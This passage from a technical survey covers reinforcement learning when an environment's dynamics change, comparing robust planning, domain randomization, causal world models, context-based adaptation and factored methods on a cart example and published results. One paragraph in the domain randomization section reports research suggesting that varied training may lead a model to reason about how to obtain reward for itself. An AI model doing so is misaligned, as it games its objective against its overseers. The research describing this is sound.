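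In the example with the risky action, suppose q is 1 now and can fall by at most 0.0001 per step. The risky action is then better for the first 26 steps even if q falls as fast as possible, and switching to the safe action afterwards guarantees 82.4 instead of 80. Replanning matters more, because an agent that observes at every step that q is still 1 keeps choosing the risky action and earns the full 100, instead of giving up 20 to protect against a fault that never happens.

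Lecarpentier and Rachelson's algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search, searches a tree of possible futures, assuming that the agent takes the best action at each of its turns and that the environment then follows the worst allowed dynamics. At a fixed depth, it uses a rough estimate of the remaining value. To keep the search manageable, it limits how far each future model can be from the current one, but not how far successive models can be from each other. On the cart, it would allow a gain of 0.95 at step 50 and 1.05 at step 51, although the true limit on a single step is 0.001. The plan is therefore more cautious than the assumption requires.

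This method doesn't forecast the change, but it still has to identify the current dynamics. That is hard when an agent may need several hundred steps to notice that q has fallen to 0.99. The method also offers little protection against abrupt changes, because only a very loose bound allows them.

### Training over many sampled dynamics

Domain randomization is common in robotics because it works with ordinary training algorithms. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor gain from ranges the designer chose. One policy trains on all these episodes, so it learns to maximize its average return over the sampled dynamics rather than its worst return.

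The two aims can lead to opposite choices. If the fault occurs in 10 percent of training episodes, the risky action averages 95.0 and the safe one 80, so training favors the risky action even though it is worth only 50.3 when the fault occurs. The safe action has the higher average only if the fault occurs in more than about 40 percent of episodes. A designer who cares about rare failures can make them more common in training than in reality, or train only on the worst tenth of episodes. Either method can lead to the safe action in this example.

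Domain randomization handles correlated changes well. If the simulator draws one gain per episode, the motor is never strong while the cart accelerates and weak while it brakes. The designer can also draw several faults together, for example by sampling a temperature that affects every joint. But the policy gets no practice with faults the simulator doesn't contain, and nothing guarantees how it will act outside the sampled ranges. Wider ranges cover more faults, but a policy without memory then has to find one way of acting that suits them all.

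More varied training may also, as a side effect, make a model more likely to come to reason about how to get reward itself. *Physics of RL* argues this for reinforcement learning using a toy mathematical model, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make such traits more common.

### Planning with many causal graphs

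An agent can also be unsure which variables affect which. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) deals with this by planning with a distribution of causal graphs. Its world model, CADY ("causally-informed dynamics"), allows only arrows from the current state and action to the next state.

Training has two stages. The first network predicts the change in every state variable from all the inputs. A method called integrated gradients then measures how much each input contributes to each prediction. It moves in a straight line from an all-zero input to the real one and adds up each input's effect. On the cart, the velocity changes by −0.1v + a, so at v = 2 and a = 1 the contributions have sizes 0.2 for velocity, 1 for the command and 0 for position. CADY takes the cube roots of these sizes, divides them by the largest and limits the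 results to between 0.02 and 0.98. It uses the resulting values, 0.58, 0.98 and 0.02, as the probabilities that each arrow exists.

The second network is the world model. For each prediction, it draws a random mask from these probabilities, and a separate small network for each state variable uses only the entries that the mask lets through. A planner tries many action sequences in this model and picks a good one, so the predictions it uses reflect many different graphs.

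An arrow's probability depends on the size of the effect as well as whether it exists. Drag certainly affects the cart's velocity, but its arrow gets only 0.58 because the effect is small. The probabilities also depend on what the first network relies on. If that network had learned from the human driver who always cancels the slope, it could give the motor no weight at all. On cart-pole, the estimated graph mostly matched the true one, but the probability of an arrow from the pole's rotation to the cart's velocity was too low.

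Murillo-González and colleagues compared CADY mainly with PETS, a world model made of several neural networks that each receive every input. To simulate a broken sensor, they froze one state variable at its last value after a tenth of each trial. CADY's performance fell by 1.6 percent less than PETS's on cart-pole and by 6.1 percent less on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. With noisy sensors, the advantages were 1.2 and 13 percent. Using many graphs helped only a little, since replacing the distribution with a single fixed graph lowered CADY's performance by 3.2 percent on cart-pole and 5.8 percent on the pushing task.

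The largest differences appeared when a simulated Jackal, a wheeled ground robot, drove over uneven terrain with noisy position estimates. The second mission included a steep climb. The table shows the percentage of successful runs, averaged over several planner settings.

| Noise variance | Mission 1, CADY | Mission 1, PETS | Mission 2, CADY | Mission 2, PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 45 | 68 | 0 |
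| 0.01 | 100 | 68 | 65 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 75 | 28 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 97 | 88 | 17 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 93 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CADY did better than PETS in most conditions and needed less than 1/250 of the computation. But its biggest leads came with little or no noise, and PETS improved on the first mission as the noise rose to 0.2. This suggests PETS had some other problem with the task, so the gap can't all be due to CADY's resistance to noise. On the steep mission, CADY lost its lead once the noise reached 0.2. Murillo-González and colleagues also ran CADY on a real Jackal without retraining it, but they report no success rates.

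One test of CADY changed the dynamics of a simulated Jackal robot after 250 steps by multiplying its commands by unknown gains. CADY predicted the next state better than the other models, both right after the change and after all the models had trained briefly on the new data. Its error rose by 0.010 when only the turning command changed and by 0.016 when the forward command changed. This fits the causal graph, in which turning affects only the robot's heading and forward speed affects both of its position coordinates.

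These are errors in predicting a single step, so they don't show how much better the robot would drive after the change. Masks don't show the size of an effect, so even a planner that samples a thousand versions of the cart's graph will still predict that a full command adds 1 to the velocity after the gain has fallen to 0.5. Correct masks can stop the error from spreading to predictions that don't depend on the motor, if the dynamics are sparse enough for such predictions to exist. The model needs new data to correct the velocity prediction itself, which is why Murillo-González and colleagues retrained theirs after the change.

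## Can a policy infer the current dynamics from recent experience?

A cart's last few commands and velocities usually reveal how strong its motor is, but a robust policy without memory doesn't use this information. A designer can instead train a policy on many versions of the environment and give it recent experience as an extra input. An encoder, often a recurrent neural network, reads the latest states, actions and rewards one step at a time and condenses them into a short vector z. The policy, written π(a | s, z), then chooses its action a from the current state s and z. All the weights stay fixed after training, but if the motor wears, the new velocities change z, which changes the commands.

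### A belief about the motor

For a cart with two possible gains, Bayes' rule gives the ideal z, and it is a single number, the probability that the motor is worn. Suppose that g is either 1 or 0.5, that both are equally likely at first, and that random gusts disturb the velocity with a standard deviation of 0.2. At v = 2 under full command, a healthy motor should give a velocity of 2.8 and a worn one 2.3. The agent observes 2.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations from the first prediction and 1 from the second. The heights of the bell curve at these distances are in the ratio 0.325 to 0.607, so the probability of a worn motor rises from 0.5 to

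0.607 / (0.325 + 0.607) = 0.65

From v = 2.5, the two predictions for the next value are 3.25 and 2.75. The agent observes 2.8, where the heights are 0.080 and 0.969, so the probability of the dynamics that predicted 2.75 rises to 0.96.

This calculation assumes that the gain never changes, so an observation from long ago counts as much as the latest one. Under full command, a typical observation multiplies the odds in favor of the true gain by about 23. After 100 steps with a healthy motor, the odds in favor of the healthy gain are about 23¹⁰⁰ to 1. If the motor then wears, it takes about another 100 steps just to bring the odds back to even.

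The agent recovers much faster if it allows for a switch. With a 1 percent chance per step that the gain changes, it adjusts its belief b before each observation:

b ← 0.99b + 0.01(1 − b)

At the start of each step, the agent now assigns a probability of at least 1 percent to the motor being worn. After a switch, one typical observation raises this probability to 19 percent, and a second raises it to 85 percent. But the agent also becomes more sensitive to noise, and a single gust slightly above three standard deviations can lead it to conclude that a healthy motor has worn.

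The harm from an outdated gain estimate depends on whether it is too high or too low. Suppose the policy is a = −0.08p/ĝ, where ĝ is the estimated gain, so that a correct estimate always gives the healthy cart's behavior. If the motor has worn to a gain of 0.5 but ĝ is still 1, the pushes are half as strong as intended. As before, this only makes the swings die out faster. But if a technician has just repaired a worn motor and ĝ is still 0.5, the pushes are twice as strong as intended. The loop is then unstable, and the swings double about every 24 steps until the command reaches its limit.

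### VariBAD, LILAC and ESCP

Real dynamics can vary in too many ways for an agent to compute an exact belief about them. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to approximate one. Its encoder outputs the mean and spread of a distribution over a hidden vector that represents the task. A second network, the decoder, uses this vector to predict the states and rewards of the entire run, including those that come after the encoding. The vector must therefore carry information about the dynamics and rewards. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder.

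Because the policy receives the spread of the belief as well as its mean, it can learn to explore when reducing its uncertainty would increase its reward. In a small grid world with a hidden goal, the VariBAD agent searched the possible squares systematically, and from the third 15-step episode on it did as well as an agent that knew the goal's position. A simpler method, which repeatedly guesses one position and goes straight there, needed six episodes. But the goal never moved during a task. VariBAD's training uses each belief as the starting point for the next, as in the first calculation for the cart, and does not allow for a switch.

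LILAC (Xie et al., 2020) assumes that the hidden vector changes between episodes and that the changes follow a pattern. The encoder infers the vector from each completed episode, and a recurrent network predicts the next vector from the sequence so far. The policy can therefore adjust from the first step of a new episode, before it has any data from that episode.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach an invisible target that moved along a circle between episodes. LILAC performed about equally well whether the target moved by 0.2 or 0.8 radians. The standard algorithm SAC, which had no hidden vector, settled on an average behavior. However, movement around a circle is easy to predict. LILAC also uses the same prediction for a whole episode, so if a motor fails at step 10, the policy keeps acting on the wrong vector until the next episode. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that it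 may be unrealistic to assume the dynamics stay fixed within an episode, and suggested updating the vector during the episode.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy*, dealt with abrupt changes. They found that the encodings of earlier methods were unstable and lagged behind the environment. Their method, ESCP, uses one training term to reduce the variation among encodings of the same environment, so that the encoding settles quickly. An encoder could satisfy this term by always producing the same encoding, so another term keeps the encodings of different environments apart. ESCP also limits how much history the encoder reads. It adapted ten times faster than earlier methods in a grid world, and its returns on five movement tasks were as good or better.

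On the cart, an encoder that reads only the last eight observations would detect a worn motor after about five steps at full command, no matter how long the motor had worked normally before. But a short history contains less evidence. At a fifth of full command, eight typical observations bring the odds to only 2.7 to 1.

| Method | When the dynamics may change | What the policy relies on | Main weakness |
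|---|---|---|---|
| VariBAD (2019) | Only when a new task begins | All experience from the current task | Old evidence outweighs new evidence after an unannounced change |
| LILAC (2020) | Between episodes, in a pattern it can learn | A prediction from earlier episodes | It can't react during an episode |
| ESCP (2022) | Abruptly, at any time | A short recent history | It forgets older experience that may become useful again |

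### In-context reinforcement learning

In-context reinforcement learning extends the same idea, usually with a transformer that reads a long record of interactions directly. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the typical result, in which the agent's performance on a new task improves as its context grows, although its parameters stay frozen. The context can contain whole past episodes, demonstrations, summaries, or memories retrieved from a database.

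One way to train such a model is algorithm distillation, in which researchers record everything a learning algorithm does as it improves at a task, including its early mistakes, and train a model to continue such records. The model may then imitate how the algorithm improves as well as its final behavior. Language models can also learn in context. *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1, after training for in-context reinforcement learning, learned to solve a version of the game Frozen Lake that it had not seen before. Run and Ding regard small studies of this kind as a proof of concept because the studies do not test whether the agent can cope with memories that have become wrong.

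In theory, transformers can handle changing environments well. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that they can approximate the strategies of specialized algorithms and achieve nearly optimal dynamic regret. In its experiments, transformers matched or outperformed such algorithms. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) analyzes a simpler problem, regression with a changing target, for a type of gated attention. Run and Ding interpret such gates as learnable forgetting factors. Whether a model learns to use them well depends on its training data.

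### Which past evidence is still valid?

In their July 2026 survey, Run and Ding call an item of context valid if it helps the agent make good decisions under the current dynamics. They measure its value as the expected return with the item minus the expected return without it. An item's age alone doesn't determine whether it is valid. A record of a full command taking the cart from v = 2 to v = 2.8 is valid while the motor is healthy, misleading once the motor has worn, and valid again after a repair. A record can also be partly valid. The same transition shows that the position increased by the old velocity, which remains true whatever happens to the motor, so an agent that discards the whole record loses correct information about the position equation.

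Run and Ding describe several ways old context can cause trouble. In context inertia, a long stretch of old evidence outweighs the new, as with the cart's 100 healthy steps. In stale imitation, the model copies the most successful episode in its context, even though the dynamics that made it successful no longer apply. Over-forgetting is the opposite problem, in which an old condition returns after the agent has discarded the relevant records.

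A longer context can therefore help an agent when familiar conditions return but hurt it when the motor steadily weakens. A test of only one situation would favor either agents that keep all their experience or agents that read only the recent part, so Run and Ding recommend testing every memory method in both. They also propose measuring recovery time, the number of steps after a change until the agent's average return reaches a chosen fraction of the best possible return under the new dynamics.

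They argue that the training data should include context that becomes wrong, because a model trained only on consistent histories learns to rely on every history. Ordinary domain randomization draws one motor gain per episode, so it produces only consistent histories if each episode starts with an empty context. To train the cart's policy to discount old evidence, a designer would also have to change the gain partway through some episodes, and following the old evidence would have to reduce reward.

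### Identifying the mode and controlling the robot

*BAPR* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) measures separately how well an agent identifies a change and how much that helps it. The main task uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. Each of four modes reverses the commands to a different set of three motors, like the cart's swapped wires. The mode changes every 250 steps without notice.

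BAPR trains one policy for a single reference mode and corrects that policy's commands for whichever mode seems to be active. Five networks compare successive states and estimate the signals that the motors actually received. The agent checks which mode would have turned its command into those signals, and updates the probabilities of the four modes with a rule much like the cart's switching rule. If it concludes that a motor is reversed, it reverses the command to that motor, and the two reversals cancel out. When the agent identifies the mode correctly, the robot behaves exactly as it would in the reference mode.

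The table shows average returns for ten training seeds. Each final policy had 8.4 million steps of training, and its weights stayed fixed during the tests.

| Method | Mode switches during the episode | Mode stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy without correction | 340 | 560 |
| ESCP with a recurrent network | 2,046 | 2,117 |
| SAC | 2,287 | 2,383 |
| BAPR with the inferred mode | 3,297 | 3,404 |
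| BAPR with the true mode | 3,422 | 3,433 |

Switching reduced ESCP's return by only about 3 percent, so stale context can't have been its main problem here. Its policy was already much worse than BAPR's when nothing changed, and it did worse on average than SAC, which had no estimate of the mode. These results cover one task with one kind of change, so they don't show that ESCP is weak in general.

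BAPR identified the correct mode 98.55 percent of the time, with a median delay of three steps after a switch. Its return was on average 1,009.9 higher than SAC's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 391.7 to 1,628.2. But it beat SAC on only seven of the ten seeds, and Zhang and colleagues had specified in advance that it should win on at least eight.

To find out why, they split BAPR's lead over SAC into two parts. The controller headroom is how much BAPR could gain over SAC if it always knew the mode, measured as BAPR's return with the true mode minus SAC's return. The inference loss is BAPR's return with the true mode minus its return with the inferred mode. BAPR's lead is the headroom, which averaged 1,134.9, minus the inference loss, which averaged 124.9.

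For the three seeds without a gain, the headroom was −2.3, 2.3 and 4.1 percent. In the first case, BAPR would have lost to SAC even with perfect knowledge of the mode. In the other two, the inference loss cancelled a small advantage. Better identification would therefore have helped only slightly. The larger problem was that training had not produced a controller much better than SAC. In a follow-up with five new seeds, BAPR beat SAC on all five, with an average return of 3,612 against 2,006.

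Accuracy also predicts reward poorly because some mistakes matter much more than others. If the agent is wrong about whether a motor is reversed, the signal is off by twice the size of the command, so a mistake about an idle motor has no immediate effect. In a second task, where a simulated arm reaches for a target, combining evidence over time instead of using only the latest transition raised accuracy from 51 to 81 percent but didn't improve the return. Zhang and colleagues also trained a SAC policy that received the mode probabilities as an input, as a context-based policy would. It scored −14.4, against −6.8 for BAPR, although a similar comparison on HalfCheetah was inconclusive.

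BAPR, however, relies on a hand-specified list of the four modes and the correction for each, and its mode estimator learned from labeled data not counted in the 8.4 million steps. A reversed motor is also unusually easy to correct for. If the cart's motor dropped to half strength, the agent would need a command of 2 to reproduce the effect of a full command. The limit is 1, so the agent would need a different policy even if it identified the change exactly.

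### Continuing to update the weights

A policy with fixed weights can adapt only in ways that its training prepared it for. An agent that continues to train can learn behavior that its original training didn't cover, but *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) describes two problems it faces. In catastrophic forgetting, learning something new severely damages performance on earlier tasks. In plasticity loss, the agent gradually becomes less able to learn anything new. The usual remedies can work against each other, since protecting old weights can slow new learning, while resetting weights erases some of what the agent has learned.

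In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) tested whether keeping earlier learning or staying able to learn matters more when an environment changes gradually. In one set of experiments, the body mass of four simulated robots followed a noisy wave, with a new value every ten episodes. In another, an agent moved through slippery rooms where a different action sometimes replaced the one it had chosen. Methods that protected earlier learning consistently did better than methods that reset parts of the network.

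Their own method uses successor features, which are predictions of how much of various quantities the agent will encounter in the future, with later steps discounted. For the cart, these quantities could be its distance from the target and the motor's effort. The value of an action is the sum of the predicted totals, each multiplied by a reward weight, such as −1 for distance and −0.1 for effort. When the motor wears, the predictions have to change, but the reward weights can stay the same.

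The method keeps several copies of the network that makes these predictions, arranged in a chain from fast to slow. Only the first copy learns directly from new experience. After each update, the weights of every copy move slightly toward those of its neighbors, and the later copies change more slowly. For example, if a weight is 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second, one exchange might change them to 0.9 and 0.05. A brief disturbance therefore barely affects the slow copies, which keep pulling the first one back toward what the agent learned earlier.

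This combination worked best when the mass changed moderately or severely. With mild changes, applying the same chain to ordinary value estimates worked better. Chains of six or nine copies generally learned better than shorter ones. Much larger ordinary networks didn't match the method on the humanoid robot, so the method's extra parameters alone don't explain its advantage there.

Chua and colleagues conclude that stability was the main bottleneck. They acknowledge that they measured only the agents' performance, not their plasticity directly, and one of the reset methods reset the agent's last layer only once, halfway through training. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these resets didn't help than that plasticity wasn't a problem. The mass in the main experiments also kept returning to earlier values, which favors an agent that remembers, although the method still helped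 when the drift had no regular cycle. This fits Yang's finding that discarding old data can hurt after a milder change.

*Simple Recipe Works* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for large pretrained robot models, which turn images and instructions into actions. Training these models on one task after another, while updating only a few parameters, worked well without special protection against forgetting. Methods designed to prevent forgetting made the models worse at learning new tasks. This may be because pretraining gives a large model representations that suit many tasks, while the smaller networks of Chua and colleagues had to build theirs as the environment changed.

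Adapting through context is usually much faster than retraining. BAPR typically needed three steps to recognize a new mode, while Yang's simulated walker needed tens of thousands of frames to recover by retraining. The comparison isn't fair, since BAPR only had to choose among four known modes and the walker had to learn new behavior. An agent can also do both. LILAC kept training its networks throughout its experiments, while its policy used the predicted hidden vector to adjust to each new episode.

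## Does it help to represent each source of change separately?

VariBAD and LILAC put everything they infer about the environment into one hidden vector. Suppose, though, that two things can change, the cart's motor gain g and a wind that adds w to its velocity at every step.

v' = 0.9v + g·a + w
p' = p + v

At v = 2 under full command, an agent expects the cart's next velocity to be 2.8 but observes 2.5. Either the motor's gain has fallen to 0.7 or a headwind has reduced the velocity by 0.3. The agent can tell which by coasting for one step, since the cart will slow from 2.5 to 2.25 if the gain has fallen and to 1.95 if there is a headwind.

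The agent could store the same information in one vector or as two separate numbers, but separate numbers may be easier to use. If only the wind changes, the agent only has to re-estimate w. If it has met weak motors and headwinds but never both at once, it can still combine what it learned about each.

### AdaRL: constant factors for each domain

In *AdaRL*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to agents that move between domains, which are versions of the environment with fixed rules. Each domain has a few change factors of its own, which describe its dynamics, its rewards and how it produces observations. For example, one cart domain might have (g, w) = (1, 0) and another (0.5, −0.3). All domains share everything else, including the masks.

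AdaRL fits this model to data from several source domains and trains one policy that takes the change factors as input. In a new domain, the agent collects a little data, estimates the change factors with all other parameters fixed, and runs the policy without further training.

The policy doesn't need every factor. In one example, the video game Pong appears at different angles and with different amounts of image noise, and the policy needs to know only the angle. Similarly, if the cart's speedometer is miscalibrated, the best command at a given true velocity stays the same, so the agent needs the calibration only to work out the true velocity.

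In 2021, Huang and colleagues tested AdaRL on cart-pole with new values of gravity, cart mass or both, either inside or outside the training range. The agent had 50 samples from each new domain. In all six conditions, AdaRL scored 14 to 23 percent higher on average than a version without masks, in which every variable could affect every other. The difference was statistically significant in five. Without masks, the method did about as well as CAVIA and PEARL, which describe each task with a single vector, so most of AdaRL's advantage over them seems to come from the masks.

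### FANS-RL: factors that evolve

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Factored Adaptation for Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, let the change factors vary over time. They call the resulting model a factored non-stationary MDP and their method FANS-RL. Each state variable i follows

sᵢ(t) = fᵢ( cᵢ ⊙ s(t−1), dᵢ ⊙ a(t−1), eᵢ ⊙ θ(t), noise )

where s is the state, a the action and θ the list of change factors. The masks cᵢ, dᵢ and eᵢ mark which entries of each affect variable i, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a zero in the mask removes an input. The function fᵢ never changes, because θ accounts for every change in the dynamics. The factors follow an equation of the same kind:

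θⱼ(t) = hⱼ( kⱼ ⊙ θ(t−1), noise )

For the cart, θ is (g, w). The velocity has the masks (0, 1) for the state (p, v), 1 for the command and (1, 1) for the factors. The position has the masks (1, 1) for the state, 0 for the command and (0, 0) for the factors. If the motor wears steadily and the wind comes in gusts that die down, the factors might follow g(t) = 0.999·g(t−1) and w(t) = 0.9·w(t−1) + noise. Their masks are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), since neither factor affects the other. The reward has its own masks and its own change factors, and these factors could describe a moving target.

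As in AdaRL, the policy receives a variable only if a path of arrows leads from it to a present or future reward. If the reward depends on the cart's distance from a target, all four variables qualify, because g and w affect v, and v affects p. If the cart only has to hold a certain speed, the policy can ignore p, because p never affects v.

This rule can keep factors the policy doesn't need, since a path means only that a factor can affect the reward. In cart-pole, the pole's mass has such a path, yet Doshi-Velez and Konidaris found that the optimal policy stayed the same when they varied the mass.

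### How the system learns the factors

FANS-RL learns its model with FN-VAE, a variational autoencoder, which is a network that compresses data into a few hidden numbers and learns by reconstructing the data from them. It has several parts:

- Two recurrent inference networks read the states, actions and rewards so far. One outputs a mean and a variance for each dynamics factor, and the other does the same for the reward factors.
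- Two further networks predict the next value of each factor from the current ones. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps these predictions close to the inferred values.
- Decoders reconstruct the current state and reward from the inferred factors, using the masks, and predict the state and reward one step ahead. If the inferred gain is too high, the predicted velocity is wrong, and training corrects the inference network.
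- A sparsity penalty grows with the number of arrows, so an arrow survives only if it improves the predictions enough. A smoothness penalty grows with the change in each factor from one step to the next, which discourages the system from treating every gust as a change in the motor.

The agent first collects some trajectories and learns the masks from them. It then freezes the masks and keeps training the rest of the model along with a SAC policy. Learning the graph takes a lot of computation, which Feng and colleagues say is the main obstacle to using the method on larger problems.

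The paper is unclear about how the agent updates the factors while it acts. The formula for the policy uses the inference networks, which take the latest experience as input, but the pseudocode uses only the prediction networks. An agent that followed the pseudocode would adjust to an unpredicted fault only through further training.

Even the inference networks can't detect a dormant fault, one that the current policy never triggers. Nguyen and Huynh observe that such methods often assume a change shows up in recent transitions or rewards.

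### What unlimited data could reveal

Feng and colleagues prove that unlimited data would determine every mask if the agent could observe the change factors directly. Time order fixes the direction of each possible arrow, so the only remaining test is whether the two variables still depend on each other when the other causes are held constant. For example, the cart's next velocity still depends on the command when v, g and w are fixed, but it doesn't depend on the position.

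When the factors are hidden, the proof uses time in their place. Each factor has a definite value at each step, so a mechanism that contains a changing factor appears to depend on time. For the cart, the relation between v, a and v' drifts, while p' = p + v holds at every step. The data therefore identify all the arrows among states, actions and rewards. They also show that something hidden affects the velocity but not the position equation.

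They don't show how many hidden factors there are or how those factors evolve. The model could replace g and w with x = g + w and y = g − w without changing any prediction. The sparsity penalty may favor the original pair, because g and w evolve independently while x and y affect each other, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. So the theory identifies where the dynamics change, which is useful, but the learned factors may not match the real sources of change.

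The result for hidden factors also assumes that they are smooth functions of time, which fits steady wear much better than random gusts or a belt that slips without warning. AdaRL's proof, which uses the domain number in place of time, assumes that a changed mechanism has an effect in the data that no combination of other variables can account for. Without this assumption, Huang and colleagues guarantee detecting only some of the changed variables.

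Both methods assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data only where the graph implies it. This assumption fails in the log of the human driver who always cancelled the slope, because the push seems to have no effect there. It can also fail when relations are deterministic, as the cart's are when there are no gusts.

The remaining assumptions of Feng and colleagues are that the graph stays fixed and that there are no hidden common causes apart from the change factors. No state variable may affect another within the same time step, so the sensors have to take readings faster than the variables interact. The proof also assumes that no other variable causes the actions. That is reasonable if the first trajectories contain random commands, but a trained policy chooses its actions from the state. With the braking rule a = −0.4v, for example, a learner can't use the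 data to separate the effect of the command from that of drag. Feng and colleagues warn that if the assumptions fail, the learned graph may be wrong, and the factored form may then bring no benefit.

### New arrows and unannounced changes

A change factor can switch an arrow off. If the motor fails completely, g becomes 0 and the command no longer affects the velocity, although the mask still has a one for that arrow. No change factor can switch on an arrow where the mask has a zero, because the zero removes the input before the function receives it.

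If someone installs a fan beside one stretch of the track, the cart's position will affect its velocity, but the velocity mask has a zero for position. The model could treat the fan as a wind that comes and goes, but it couldn't predict that wind from the cart's position. New kinds of change cause the same trouble. Feng and colleagues say a model trained on changes in gravity will do poorly if the wind starts to change instead.

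FANS-RL handles abrupt changes by holding the factors constant between change points, which it must be given in advance. These points must come at the ends of episodes or at the same steps in every episode. It updates the factors only at these points, and the training loss leaves out one-step predictions that would cross them. If a belt slipped at any other time, the agent would keep its old estimate until the next scheduled update. BAPR, by contrast, needed no notice of a change, but it did need a list of possible modes.

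### The 2022 experiments

Feng and colleagues tested FANS-RL on HalfCheetah, on a simulated Sawyer robot arm and on the simulated four-legged robot Minitaur. HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed. The table shows average final returns over ten runs. TRIO is a method that trains on a family of tasks and then tracks their hidden parameters. The last column is for an agent that knew everything about the changes.

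| Task | What changed | SAC | Best competing method | FANS-RL | Informed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Wind, between episodes | −113.4 | −70.1 (LILAC) | −32.6 | −24.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Wind, every ten steps | −107.5 | −65.1 (VariBAD) | −54.0 | −48.2 |
| HalfCheetah | Wind, continuously | −112.0 | −58.4 (LILAC) | −24.8 | −12.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Which joint was disabled | −30.5 | −17.3 (VariBAD) | −15.1 | −9.6 |
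| HalfCheetah | Target speed | −131.5 | −53.1 (TRIO) | −38.7 | −10.9 |
| HalfCheetah | Wind and target speed | −105.3 | −38.6 (VariBAD) | −36.2 | −15.2 |
| Sawyer-Reaching | Target position | −52.5 | −28.1 (TRIO) | −9.7 | 6.4 |
| Minitaur | Mass, continuously | −6.1 | −5.5 (LILAC) | 6.3 | 31.3 |
| Minitaur | Mass, every 20 steps | −9.6 | 8.5 (LILAC) | 20.2 | 44.9 |
| Minitaur | Mass and target speed | −8.7 | 21.5 (VariBAD) | 40.2 | 43.0 |

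Among the methods that had to infer the changes, FANS-RL had the highest average return in every setting. Its lead was statistically significant except on HalfCheetah with changing wind and target speed, where it was not clearly better than LILAC or VariBAD. This exception is surprising because separate factors should help most when two things change at once. On Minitaur, with the same kind of combined change, FANS-RL had nearly twice the return of its closest competitor. Most of the changes followed sine waves, which a prediction network can learn easily. The Sawyer-Reaching scores are also hard to interpret, since the stated reward is minus a distance and can't add up to the positive return reported for the informed agent.

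In Sawyer-Peg, a robot arm had to insert a peg using only camera images. FANS-RL reached an average return of 18.01, against 12.45 for ZeUS, a method with a single hidden vector, and 6.38 for the next best method. The target position changed between episodes while the dynamics stayed the same, so this result doesn't test how well FANS-RL handles changes in dynamics. Feng and colleagues took the competitors' scores from the ZeUS paper instead of rerunning the methods. Their theorems don't apply here, because nothing guarantees that the variables a network extracts from images are the true causal ones.

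To find out which parts mattered, they removed them one at a time. They credit the factored representation with the largest gain, followed by the prediction of the next state. The factored representation here seems to mean the masks, which fits the AdaRL results. Another test merged the inference networks for dynamics and reward into one, and keeping them apart helped when both changed. No test kept the masks while replacing separate dynamics factors with a single mixed vector, so the experiments don't isolate the value of separating, say, wind from gravity. (Zhang, Li and colleagues later compared their causal-origin method with FN-VAE.)

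### One context vector or two?

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning*. They trained models of a four-legged robot's dynamics on many combinations of terrain and robot properties, such as payload and motor settings. CAVIA represented each combination with one context vector, while their method, DMCM, used one vector for the terrain and another for the robot. Both methods had the same total number of context parameters. A walking policy then received these vectors as inputs.

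DMCM needs labels identifying which factor differs between training tasks. It orders the tasks so that only one factor changes at a time, and updates only that factor's vector. This is a much easier problem than in FANS-RL, where the sources of change are unknown.

The table shows successful runs out of 2,000 in simulation.

| Conditions | No context | One vector | Two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
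| Steep stairs, within the training range | 1,580 | 1,905 | 1,892 |
| Terrain outside the training range | 205 | 149 | 281 |
| Robot properties outside the training range | 48 | 500 | 602 |

Within the training range, separating the factors made almost no difference. Outside it, two vectors did better than one, although the robot still failed in most runs. On unfamiliar terrain, a single vector did worse than no context.

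Separate vectors also let Kim and colleagues combine experience from different places. They recorded 20 seconds of a real robot walking on flat ground with weaker motor settings than any in training. They combined the resulting robot vector with a stair vector, and the robot climbed real stairs. In a simpler task, fitting sine curves, a single vector was best when the training data covered every combination of height and shift, but separate vectors were better when many combinations were missing. Using more vectors than there were factors slowed adaptation.

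### When the graph itself varies

FANS-RL uses one graph throughout, whereas *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses several. For example, pushing a door opens it only when it is unlocked, so the arrow from "push" to "open" exists only in some situations. The paper's Meta-Causal Graph contains one graph for each such situation, or "meta state", and a rule that assigns every observed state to a meta state.

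A network learns the rule by matching each state to the nearest of a limited number of learned codes, then turning that code into a probability for every possible arrow between variables. The agent receives a curiosity reward for reaching states where these probabilities are uncertain. In those states, the agent sets one variable to a chosen value and checks how the distribution of the others changes.

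Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent can recover the meta states, apart from their names, under two conditions, even if it allows for more meta states than exist. Pooling data from several meta states must always yield a graph with all their arrows, and for each arrow, the agent needs an intervention on exactly one of the two variables that the arrow connects. But some states may be impossible to reach, and interventions can be expensive. *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts (2025)* notes that when a graph changes with hidden conditions, some of the system's possible states may never occur in the data, and an algorithm may be unable to tell others apart.

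The experiments included control tasks. In a simulated system of objects whose graph depends on their state, planning with the learned model achieved 17 to 24 percent more reward than the best competing method in one version and 3 to 5 percent more in another. These figures are based on averages over eight runs, and the results varied widely between runs. In a task with a robot arm and magnetic objects, the reward was 3.19, compared with 2.85 for the next best method.

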